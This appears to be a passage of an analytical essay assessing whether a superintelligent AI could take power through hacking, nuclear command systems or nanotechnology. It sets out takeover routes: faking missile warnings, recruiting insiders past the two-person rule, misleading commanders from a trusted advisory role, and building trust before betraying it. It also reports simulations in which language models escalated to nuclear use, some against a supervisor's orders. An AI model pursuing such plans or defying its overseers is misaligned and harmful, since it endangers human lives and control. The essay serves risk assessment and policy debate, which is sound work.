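An AI model that can find software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner. Mythos has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, according to *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* from New Zealand's NCSC. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes how the UK government is testing frontier models in its cyber defence. Two pilot schemes have helped the government find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities across its systems, ITPro reports. AISI also spent two weeks using several models to look for mistakes in a test version of its research platform, and fixed several real ones.

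AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* adds that AI can help people detect and respond to attacks. That would make a real network harder to attack than the ranges, where nobody responded.

Defenders have some advantages. They can examine their own code without breaking in, and trusted organisations often get the newest models first. But finding a flaw does not fix it, and a defender who repairs 99 of 100 flaws may still lose to an attacker who finds the last one. Haigh wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, and to take systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. Many organisations will find it difficult to take these systems offline because they still depend on them.

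The defenders' head start also depends on the attacker using an older model. If the hostile system were the newest model, defenders would have to rely on weaker models or copies of the attacker. The copies might be very good at finding the same flaws, but defenders could not safely assume that the copies would report them.

According to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence and security institute, if attackers and defenders have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage is likely to shift to areas where people can still add something, such as niche skills, operations that combine computers with physical equipment, and insiders. Insiders already have passes and passwords, and their colleagues may not question what they are doing. An AI would have more reason to look for insiders as defenders got better at repairing software.

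## Could an AI break into or trigger nuclear command systems?

In the simplest version of the nuclear argument, an AI hacks into a base and launches the missiles. An AI trying to start a nuclear war might have a better chance if it convinced a government that it was under attack, so that the government launched its own weapons. An AI could also try to stop a country from retaliating, or become an adviser that commanders trust. Each plan needs a different kind of access, and greater intelligence would help much more with some than with others.

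### How states control nuclear weapons

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) begins with warning of an attack. In the United States, satellites watch for the heat of missile launches, and radars track the missiles in flight. Officers judge whether a warning is real and tell the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The order then goes out in code to the crews of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, who check that it is genuine before acting on it.

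Three safeguards often come up in public discussions:

- An air gap is a physical separation between a computer network and all outside networks, including the internet.
- The two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together, so that nobody can carry out a critical step alone.
- A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone without the code from arming it.

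Countries use these safeguards in different ways and keep most of the details secret, so outsiders can't check how well they work.

Nuclear command relies on many systems rather than a single network. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. He adds that a "staggering number" of ordinary military networks, sensors and weapons also feed into the nuclear system or could connect to it. The other eight nuclear-armed states have their own systems, and he thinks some of these states separate nuclear from non-nuclear equipment even less clearly than the US does.

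With so many systems, an attacker is more likely to get into at least one, but an intruder in a system that schedules repairs cannot order a launch from there. Shanahan also says that no simulation captures how the whole nuclear enterprise would behave in a real crisis. He means this as a warning to defenders, but attackers have no exact copy to practise on either.

### An unauthorised launch

To cause a launch against a leader's wishes, an attacker would have to send launch crews an order they accepted as genuine, or take control of the weapons without the crews. The designers tried to ensure that no single failure would make either possible. In Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a former officer at the US National Military Command Center writes that nuclear policy never left the final decision to "a machine, a single technician, or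 an unexplained process".

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think that the age of the technology also helps protect nuclear weapons from hacking. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.) The first nuclear weapons contained no computers, and the missiles that carry modern ones could work with 1950s technology. They write that the weapons "are not networked" and that nobody can hack them directly, but they think an advanced AI might be able to attack the systems that transmit launch orders.

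*Things That Go Boom*, a podcast from Inkstick, gives a less comforting answer. Its presenter says that nuclear weapons and their command systems are all vulnerable to cyberattack because they use computers. Both answers can be right, because an isolated computer may have flaws that an outsider can't reach. But isolation sometimes fails. Around 2010, the malicious program Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection. According to press reports, the United States and Israel built Stuxnet together, so the attackers had two governments' money and spies.

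A more intelligent attacker would find flaws in software faster, but it would first need to see the software. The models that solved AISI's hardest cyber range started inside the network and could explore it for hours. An AI outside an isolated military network can't study the network's software unless somebody gives it a copy.

Codes set an even clearer limit on what intelligence can do. A random eight-digit code has 100 million possibilities, and a superintelligence is no more likely than a person to guess it on the first try. It could do better only if people had chosen the code badly or protected it carelessly.

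An AI could instead try to win over people who already have access. The two-person rule makes this harder, since one traitor is not enough. If an AI had a 1% chance of recruiting any given officer, its chance of recruiting two particular officers would be one in 10,000, provided the attempts were independent. They might not be independent, because a convincing false order could fool both officers at once, and their loyalty would lead them to obey it. To send such an order, the attacker would still need the right codes and communication links.

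No unauthorised nuclear launch is known to have occurred in more than eighty years. All the attackers in that time were human, so the record is only limited evidence about what a superintelligence could do. But intelligence by itself seems to help less here than with the other plans, because most of what an attacker would need to obtain is secret, locked up or under somebody else's control.

### A false warning

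Codes and two-person rules don't prevent a launch if a leader gives a real order for a mistaken reason. An attacker who could convince a government that missiles were on their way would not need to control any weapons, because the government's own officers would carry out the order to launch.

A false warning of nuclear attack has already occurred without anyone tampering with the system. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently fooled the satellites.

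Petrov later said he didn't expect the United States to start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radars showed nothing. US-Soviet relations were terrible, since Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. But Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too, so nobody knows how close it came to starting a war.

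There was also a good statistical reason to doubt the warning. Suppose a system reports a false attack once every ten years on average, while real attacks come once every thousand years. Then about 99 alarms in 100 are false. But if a crisis makes leaders think a real attack is about as likely as a false alarm, they should give an alarm an even chance of being real. To make leaders believe a false warning, an AI would therefore have to make them expect an attack as well as interfere with the sensors.

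Greater intelligence could help an AI provoke a nuclear strike, since it could wait for a crisis or make one worse with forged evidence. Shanahan warns that an adversary could fabricate audio or video of leaders making statements during a crisis. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and shared them online. But ordering a nuclear strike is a much bigger step than sharing a fake picture. A leader who received a warning would normally hear from officers who had compared data from several kinds of sensor, so an attacker would have to fool all of them consistently or deceive the people who read them.

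Leaders may not have long to make these comparisons. According to AI Frontiers, they have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and choose a response. New gliding missiles could cut that to less than ten minutes, because they manoeuvre around sensors and get much closer before anyone detects them. If so, states are making false warnings more dangerous by their own choice of weapons, even without a hostile AI.

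Governments can also refuse to launch on a warning alone. A leader who is confident that some weapons would survive an attack can wait to see whether any warheads explode, and still retaliate if they do. But if a government expects to lose all its weapons in the first strike, it has a strong reason to launch at once. A false warning is therefore more dangerous when states doubt that they could retaliate after an attack.

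### Disabling a state's ability to retaliate

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. This is the basis of nuclear deterrence, since attacking such a state would be suicidal. A government seeking to dominate its rivals might want to remove their second-strike capability, and so might an AI that controlled or advised that government. An AI that only wanted to start a war would not need to remove it.

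In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, 80,000 Hours (2026) interviewed two researchers from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace about whether AI could let a country attack a nuclear rival without suffering retaliation. An attacker could try to find and destroy all of the rival's weapons at once, disable its command networks, or shoot down the missiles the rival fired back. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Goldstein and Salib discuss, expects superintelligent AI to use better sensors to find the weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them.

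Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Winter-Levy says they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and the sea is full of other noises. He grants that AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, or invent a new method of detection. But the defenders would respond, for example with decoys or by playing recordings of submarines under water. Missile launchers on lorries are easier to find because they are on land, but Lalwani points out that their crews can move them at night or under cloud, and cover roads with netting. These defences are cheap and don't require advanced AI.

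This attacker has to succeed against every target, whereas an intruder looking for money can choose the weakest, as section 5 explains. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Its chance of finding all ten is only about 60%. Even at 99% for each submarine, it has nearly a one in ten chance of missing at least one, and Winter-Levy says that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The chances would not be fully independent, because a new way of detecting submarines might reveal all of them together, but the attacker would still have to be sure that it had worked for every submarine.

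Disabling the command network looks easier, because the attacker wouldn't have to find each weapon. In October 2010, officers at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles, about a ninth of America's land-based missiles, for most of an hour. The Air Force blamed faulty equipment and found no sign of an attack. But when the Inkstick podcast asked Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center when hacking began to feel like a threat to nuclear security, she named that day.

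The Wyoming fault shows that a single failure can cut the link to many weapons at once, but it did not leave the country defenceless. The Air Force said it could still have launched the missiles by command from an aircraft, and the submarines and bombers were unaffected. An attacker would also have to cut off the backup links for long enough to prevent a launch.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani regard cyberattack as perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. They think command networks probably have exploitable flaws. An attack might only need to delay the response until the attacker had destroyed the remaining launchers and submarines. But nobody can test such an attack on a real nuclear network without risking an accidental war, so the attacker could never be confident that it would work.

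Some countries have also prepared to retaliate without working links to their leaders. British submarines carry letters from the prime minister telling their commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to make retaliation possible after its leaders were dead. In such countries, cutting the command links could lead to the strike that the attacker wanted to prevent.

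The interview took place in November 2025, before the large improvement in hacking skill that AISI measured in 2026, so Winter-Levy and Lalwani's estimate of how hard it would be to get into a network may be out of date. Their point about testing should hold up better, because it does not depend on how good the hackers are. A superintelligence might learn enough by watching the network to make a test unnecessary, but it would also have to predict what frightened officers would do when their screens went blank. A president who had to approve the strike would have little evidence that it would work beyond the AI's own prediction.

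An attack that worked almost perfectly could still be a catastrophe for the attacker. China has about 600 warheads, according to AI Frontiers, so an attack that destroyed 95% of them would leave about 30. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think most leaders would not take that risk. They also point out that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world, and that it later lost to much weaker opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan. These cases fit the evidence in section 3 that better technology doesn't automatically bring political control.

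Deterrence works only on an attacker with something to lose, which might include an AI that depends on human industry (see section 10). Winter-Levy also accepts that very fast progress could outpace a rival's defences for a while. A country that used AI to analyse intelligence might improve quickly without its rivals noticing, so they would not know to adapt.

If they did notice, their response might be the greater danger. Goldstein and Salib expect states that fear for their arsenals to protect them more heavily. A government might allow more people to order a launch, or build a system that launches automatically unless somebody regularly stops it. Either measure would make retaliation more certain, but also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. This could happen even if no AI were able to disable anyone's weapons, as long as governments feared that one could.

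### Advice from AI systems

An AI that commanders consult already has a form of access that an outside attacker would have to gain. It could make an attack seem more likely than it was, leave out a peaceful option, or exaggerate the chance that a strike would succeed, without breaking into anything or giving an order.

Sources disagree about how close AI already is to nuclear decisions. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any state planning to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. The Nuclear Threat Initiative said in 2026 that states were already integrating AI into nuclear systems. They may differ partly in which systems they count as nuclear, because Shanahan considers AI in neighbouring systems "all but certain". He also quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2025 that AI would speed up decision-making but remain subordinate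 to humans.

The AI Frontiers essay gives several reasons why governments will not let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. An enemy could mislead an AI by manipulating its data, and there are no past nuclear wars to train one on. Political leaders are confident in their own judgement and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. Dictators are even less inclined to share power. Militaries also have little use for AI in this role, because nuclear weapons are mostly aimed at large targets that planners chose in advance. Researchers found no requests for using AI in nuclear decisions among more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military.

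These are good reasons to doubt that a government would formally hand over its weapons, but they are less convincing as reasons to doubt that AI could influence its decisions. The essay says that leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement, but their judgement depends on what they have read and heard. Shanahan warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the intelligence they receive. A general could reject every recommendation from a machine and still rely on a human analyst who had used one. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise predicts that AI will matter mainly by changing how people think about escalation and risk.

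People tend to trust machines too much, especially when they are tired, frightened and short of time. An honest but mistaken AI could mislead them as easily as a hostile one. The main protections are independent sources of information, experienced officers who are willing to disagree, and rules that require analysts to say when they have used AI.

Greater intelligence might weaken these protections, because militaries have more reason to use a system that gives better advice. An AI that had been right a hundred times would have more influence the next time, and a hostile one could wait until it had that influence. Of the nuclear examples, this one best supports the argument that intelligence brings power, since being good at the job could help an AI get the access it needed. It would still depend on people to give it the job and act on its advice.

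### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Several researchers have tested how language models act when given a leader's role. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and then secretly chose an action. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

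At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The only exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, which ran for 40 turns without a nuclear strike. In 76% of games, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, which could destroy the enemy's homeland. The table shows the share of its games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
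|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated a slightly less extreme choice. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear action, which included threats, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. In a summary of the study, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne writes that the models showed little horror at the prospect of all-out nuclear war.

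GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it seem much safer than it was. However, each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference.

The games also encouraged aggression in some ways. Payne gave the models victory conditions and told some of them that their opportunity might not come again. There were only 21 games, and he didn't run the same games with human players, so the results don't show whether people would have behaved better.

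Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a larger and simpler test in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. Jensen and colleagues varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording to produce 9,514 questions. They put each question to eight models five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

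In the escalation scenarios, models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models chose nuclear threats much more often. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. The models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of cases when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in military policy.

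The two studies' results are closer than they look, because Payne counts whole games while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. Games in Payne's study averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one. The difference in counting therefore explains part of the gap between 2% and 95%. The rest probably comes from the pressure that builds up during a game and the different scenarios.

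Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. All five answers to an escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of these questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked only once would not see this inconsistency. But this study has no human answers for comparison either, and its listed choices did not include negotiating, asking for more information or consulting allies, all of which real advisers can do.

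It is unclear whether more capable models would be safer advisers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes earlier simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this. The newest models may behave differently. Researchers gave the models their authority in all of these experiments, so the results don't show whether a model could obtain it. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", though he noted that militaries already use models to support decisions.

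### Promises to keep humans in control

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a non-binding agreement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now made some commitment of this kind. A US defence law for 2025 also calls for keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions.

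On 19 October 2026, India told a UN committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). A month later, Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, citing the South China Morning Post, said that the three countries were seeking an agreement on human control around a summit in Shenzhen. It also said that no nuclear-armed state supported a December 2025 UN resolution calling for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems. The nuclear states reportedly objected that the resolution's vague language could restrict military development.

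A promise that a human will decide does little to protect against false warnings or bad advice, since a human decides in both cases. In a 2022 working paper for the UN, France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a broader promise of human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear weapons, although the paper does not mention AI. Shanahan notes that similar wording appeared in the draft American declaration on military AI but not in the final version.

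The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states must turn the general principle into working safeguards. Shanahan suggests requiring anyone who prepares options for using nuclear weapons to disclose whether generative AI contributed to the assessments behind them, a rule that a government could adopt without waiting for its rivals. An officer who knew that AI had contributed could ask for a second assessment from people who had not used the same model. There may be no time to find out during a crisis, so the disclosure would have to reach leaders with the advice.

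## Could an AI design and build nanotechnology weapons?

An AI that attacked a nuclear command system would be trying to reach existing weapons that soldiers guard. Nobody has built nanotechnology weapons, so an AI would have to invent them and then find a way to make them. Because invention takes a lot of thinking, this case should support the argument that superhuman intelligence brings practical power better than the nuclear case does.

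### Drexler's factories

The engineer Eric Drexler introduced the public to molecular nanotechnology in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He described "assemblers", devices that would hold reactive molecules in the right position to bond and so could build almost anything, including more assemblers. According to Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003), Drexler expected assemblers to bring something close to immortality and to open up the solar system. But he also warned, forty years ago, that "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" threatened life on Earth.

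Chemists normally mix substances and let the molecules collide at random. Drexler wanted to make chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting parts, a method called mechanosynthesis. In his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), he worked out how a factory using this method could fit on a desktop. Its smallest devices would make tiny parts by mechanosynthesis. Conveyors would take these to larger devices, which would join them into bigger parts until the product was large enough to pick up. The factory could build another factory, but the design involves no swarms of self-copying robots.

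Drexler expected such factories to be extremely productive because small things can move back and forth very quickly. A part of length L moving at speed v takes about L/v seconds to travel its own length, so it can repeat a movement roughly

f ≈ v/L

times a second. An arm one metre long, moving at one metre per second, can make about one movement a second. An arm a millionth as long, moving at the same speed, can make about a million. If each arm handles objects in proportion to its own size, a factory full of tiny arms can process its own weight in material a million times as fast. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it leaves out how often a tiny arm makes a mistake.

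### The argument with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought assemblers were impossible. In a 2001 Scientific American article, quoted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, he wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". He argued that an assembler would need many fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that the fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, since an atom that bonded to a finger might not detach.

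Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded together, so a machine only has to position the molecule, much as enzymes do in living cells. Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but pointed out that they work in water and cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler replied that his factories contained no enzymes and would bring molecules together without liquid.

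Smalley was not satisfied. He compared mechanosynthesis to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. If a robot arm pushed two molecules together, he said, they would react, but usually not as intended. He suspected that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Drexler was right about the fingers, because Smalley had attacked a design nobody was defending. He also had a good reply to Smalley's claim that controlled chemistry needs water. In a 2004 letter, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he wrote that he knew of no scientist willing to endorse it. Smalley's point about the short list was better, but somebody had to try the reactions to settle it.

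The US National Research Council came to much the same view in 2006, in a review that Congress ordered. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* quotes the council's conclusion that nobody could reliably predict the error rates, speed or range of reactions of such manufacturing systems. The reviewers knew of no experiments that would support a prediction, and recommended doing some. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, later found little consensus about whether the technology is feasible or when anyone might develop it. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, complain that older, speculative papers still dominate the subject.

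### From proteins to "diamondoid bacteria"

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes a scenario in which an AI designs proteins and gets people to make them without knowing who they are working for. The proteins assemble themselves into a microscopic factory, which builds machinery out of stronger materials. This machinery then makes "diamondoid bacteria", tiny robots that run on sunlight, copy themselves using elements from the air, spread around the world and attack everyone at once. Yudkowsky calls this scenario a lower bound because he expects a superintelligence to think of something better.

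The step from proteins to diamond is the hardest to believe. Proteins mostly work in water, whereas the proposed tools for building diamond are so reactive that stray hydrogen would ruin them. A protein factory would therefore have to build a dry, airless workshop, where completely different machinery would take over. Drexler also proposed going in stages, from machines that work in liquid to ones with more control, but he presented this as a large engineering programme. An AI might avoid the problem by choosing a material that organisms already make, such as the silica in the shells of some algae, though the result would be weaker than diamond.

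The blogger titotal, a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, investigated the scenario in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). Yudkowsky coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", which is not a scientific term. He commented that he now mostly says "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" makes people worry that nobody knows how to build the diamond structure.

The new wording is easier to defend, but it leaves out much of what made the robots special. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, also hold together the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Another commenter pointed out that designers wanted diamond for its stiffness, which would keep each part exactly where the machine put it. Floppier machines would have to rely on random movement and constant repair, as cells do. Someone is more likely to be able to build robots that resemble living things,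 but there is less reason to expect such robots to do much that a microbe can't.

### Two carbon atoms on a diamond surface

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle took up Drexler's ideas in 2000 and formed the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose group of researchers who wanted to build a diamond factory. They planned to begin by making diamond with mechanosynthesis. Then they would assemble the parts, run huge numbers of assembly lines side by side, and build a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to have commercial factories by 2030.

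Their first task was to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. This is hard because, as titotal explains, a tool this small can't grip anything. It is like laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then pulling your hand away. If the glue on your hand is stronger than the glue on the wall, the brick comes away with your hand.

The researchers designed a tool with two germanium atoms holding the carbon pair, because they hoped germanium would release the pair more easily than carbon would. They then calculated the energy at each stage in electronvolts (eV). For comparison, breaking an ordinary bond between two carbon atoms takes 3 to 4 eV. Lowering the pair onto the diamond released about 3 eV, so that step would happen readily. Pulling the tool away and leaving the pair behind meant crossing an energy barrier of about 5 eV. The pull could supply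 that much energy, but lifting the pair back off the diamond with the tool took less.

In a simulation of the atoms' motion, the germanium tool failed four times out of five. A version with silicon in place of germanium failed every time. The calculations also suggested that two tools would fuse if their tips met. A later paper claimed that the germanium tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation. The blogger found this surprising but did not know the method well enough to judge it. Better theory might have explained why the results differed, but an experiment would have shown whether the tool worked.

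By 2007 the group had analysed 65 reaction sequences and nine tools. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, agreed to test some of these in a laboratory, although he had criticised the whole approach a few years earlier. The work began in 2008 with about $3 million in funding for five years. After ten months on diamond, his team had only a few poor images of the surface and switched to silicon.

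Moriarty told titotal that the main problem was the tip of the microscope. When the tip loses its shape on silicon, researchers can often repair it by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. Diamond surfaces are also difficult to prepare. The team used the tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch on silicon but did not place any carbon atoms.

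The collaboration had spent years calculating how a tool would release two atoms, and then the experimenters could not see the surface well enough to try it. A researcher who only did calculations would probably not have expected this, but Moriarty, who had spent years in a laboratory, had warned in 2004 that getting a good tip took a great deal of time and patience. A superintelligence could read his warning now, but it could not read about difficulties that nobody has run into yet.

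The failure is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do. The collaboration had only one experimental team and little money, with donated time and equipment worth around $200,000 a year until 2007. A cleverer planner might have started with silicon. Kokotajlo, commenting on the essay, said that the failure of Yudkowsky's first guess was "very little evidence" about what a million superintelligences could achieve. He compared it to the nineteenth century, when someone could have predicted flying machines without knowing how to build one. The comparison is fair, but people also made predictions that did not come true. Trouble with the best-known example should make us at least a little less confident in the general claim.

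### What titotal and Kokotajlo disagree about

The two went on to compare their estimates. Both said that they were guessing.

| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Is a self-copying, general-purpose factory made of diamond-like material possible at all? | About 80% | 0–10% |
| Is self-copying technology beyond present life possible in some material? | About 95% | Above 95% |
| Could a million superintelligences build something of this kind within a few years? | About 50% | Probably not |

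Kokotajlo and titotal gave very different estimates for diamond, but the difference matters little because Kokotajlo gave only about a 5% chance that the technology would use it. Some other material, he thought, would probably be good enough and easier to work with. They also agree less on the second question than their similar numbers would imply, because Kokotajlo meant something dramatically more impressive than ordinary life, while titotal meant something better than bacteria and viruses and had no idea how much better it could be.

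They mainly disagree about how long the work would take. Kokotajlo thinks a project of this kind needs ideas, computing power and experiments. Superintelligences would have plenty of ideas, so he expects either computing power or experiments to run short. Nobody knows how much of either the project would need, so his guesses span many orders of magnitude.

Suppose, for example, that the project needs between ten thousand and ten billion experiments, and that each factor of ten in that range is equally likely. An AI that could run ten million experiments would have a 50% chance of success, since ten million is halfway along the range in factors of ten. With only a hundred thousand, its chance would be about 17%. A large cut in laboratory space would therefore make success less likely but not rule it out. However, these probabilities depend on the assumed range, and we have little evidence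 about where it should begin and end.

The essay's main reply is that relying on people would slow down an AI working in secret. If it employed people in a laboratory, they would work at human speed. To do without them, it would first need an automated laboratory, which people would have to build, probably over several years. Kokotajlo answered that people following an AI's instructions could work faster than human researchers usually do, and that the laboratory might take less than a year to build. However, he was imagining a million superintelligences working openly with "an obedient human nation of servants".

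An AI with an obedient nation would already have enormous power, so nanotechnology would not explain how it got that power. The blogger also doubted that the superintelligences would all cooperate, and expected someone in the nation to warn the rest of the world. If the AI could control people's minds well enough to prevent such a warning, it would have little need for nanotechnology.

There is a better version of Kokotajlo's argument. Companies already connect AI models to automated laboratories because they want the results (section 4), and they might build much larger laboratories for a superintelligence that promised new medicines. The AI would then need some of their trust and a way to hide part of its work, but it would not need a nation of servants. Kokotajlo also said that if nanotechnology took ten years or more, the AIs would probably have better ways of taking over. It would then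 matter much less whether nanotechnology is possible.

### Building with atoms in 2026

titotal judged in 2023 that research on diamond mechanosynthesis was "fairly dead". Moriarty said at the time that nobody had used a microscope tip to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure. Their assessment now needs some revision, because CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has found a way around the problem with tips.

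The company uses a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp tip over a surface and detects single atoms by measuring a tiny electric current. Researchers often don't know how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual setup. They scattered tall molecules over a silicon surface and held a flat silicon probe above them. Each molecule acts as a tip that scans the probe, and researchers know the molecule's structure because chemists designed it. The molecule can also react with the probe, after which the researchers move on to a fresh one. They removed a single chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 attempts.

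In May 2026, the company reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) that it could add atoms as well. The researchers removed hydrogen from chosen places on a silicon surface and put pairs of carbon atoms there. They succeeded in placing a first pair in 93% of attempts and a second pair beside it in 97%. Adding another pair on top of one of these, to make a chain of four atoms, worked in 92% of attempts, and doing the same to its neighbour worked in 84%. Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70% chance of completing the sequence without a mistake. Their largest pattern contained 18 carbon atoms.

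The molecule that carries the carbon has a germanium atom at the point where the carbon must detach, much like the tool in the earlier simulations. Freitas and Merkle are among the researchers on the new work. Their calculations seemed useless when the diamond experiments failed, but at least one of the ideas behind those calculations has now worked in a laboratory, though on silicon.

Preparing the surface made a big difference. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same molecule on bare silicon and left the carbon behind in only about 54% of attempts. In many of the other attempts, the molecule pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. They then made a new molecule for removing silicon, with shorter legs and carbon in place of the germanium, and it succeeded in all 163 attempts. Even so, its true failure rate could still be about 2%, which would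 be far too high for building a machine with millions of parts.

These results count against Smalley's claim that precise chemistry needs something like an enzyme in a liquid, because the reactions took place in a vacuum. They do not yet show that his list of reliable reactions is long. So far, the company has mainly shown that it can remove hydrogen and silicon and add pairs of carbon atoms. Its own staff wrote all three papers, it hopes to sell the technology, and it keeps the data private, so it would be useful for another laboratory to repeat the work.

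This work gives some support to both sides of the argument about intelligence. Swapping the tip and the surface was a clever idea, and a superintelligence might have had it years earlier. But the company also had to make new molecules, manufacture silicon probes and build its own equipment, and it learned which reactions worked by making hundreds of attempts.

A self-copying machine would be vastly larger than anything the company has made. The Nanofactory Collaboration estimates that a complex medical robot a thousandth of a millimetre across might contain many billions of atoms. The company's best success rate for placing carbon is 97%, which would give a sequence of 100 placements about a 5% chance of finishing without an error. Repairs would help, and Blue and colleagues have already removed a misplaced atom. A billion placements would also take about 1,900 years at one a minute, so a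 builder would need huge numbers of tools working together. The company placed carbon at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Atoms move about more at higher temperatures, and researchers at Ruhr University Bochum argue that this movement undermines attempts to control them precisely.

Larger building blocks would reduce the number of steps. If each block contained 1,000 atoms, a machine of a billion atoms would need a million placements, which would take about two years at one a minute. Drexler had moved in this direction by 2015, when he proposed "molecular additive manufacturing" in *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*. Machines would position ready-made molecular blocks. He also thought that programmable positioning could speed up experiments, which would ease the shortage that concerns titotal. A similar design, a "molecular printer",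 appears in the Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023).

### DNA and designed proteins

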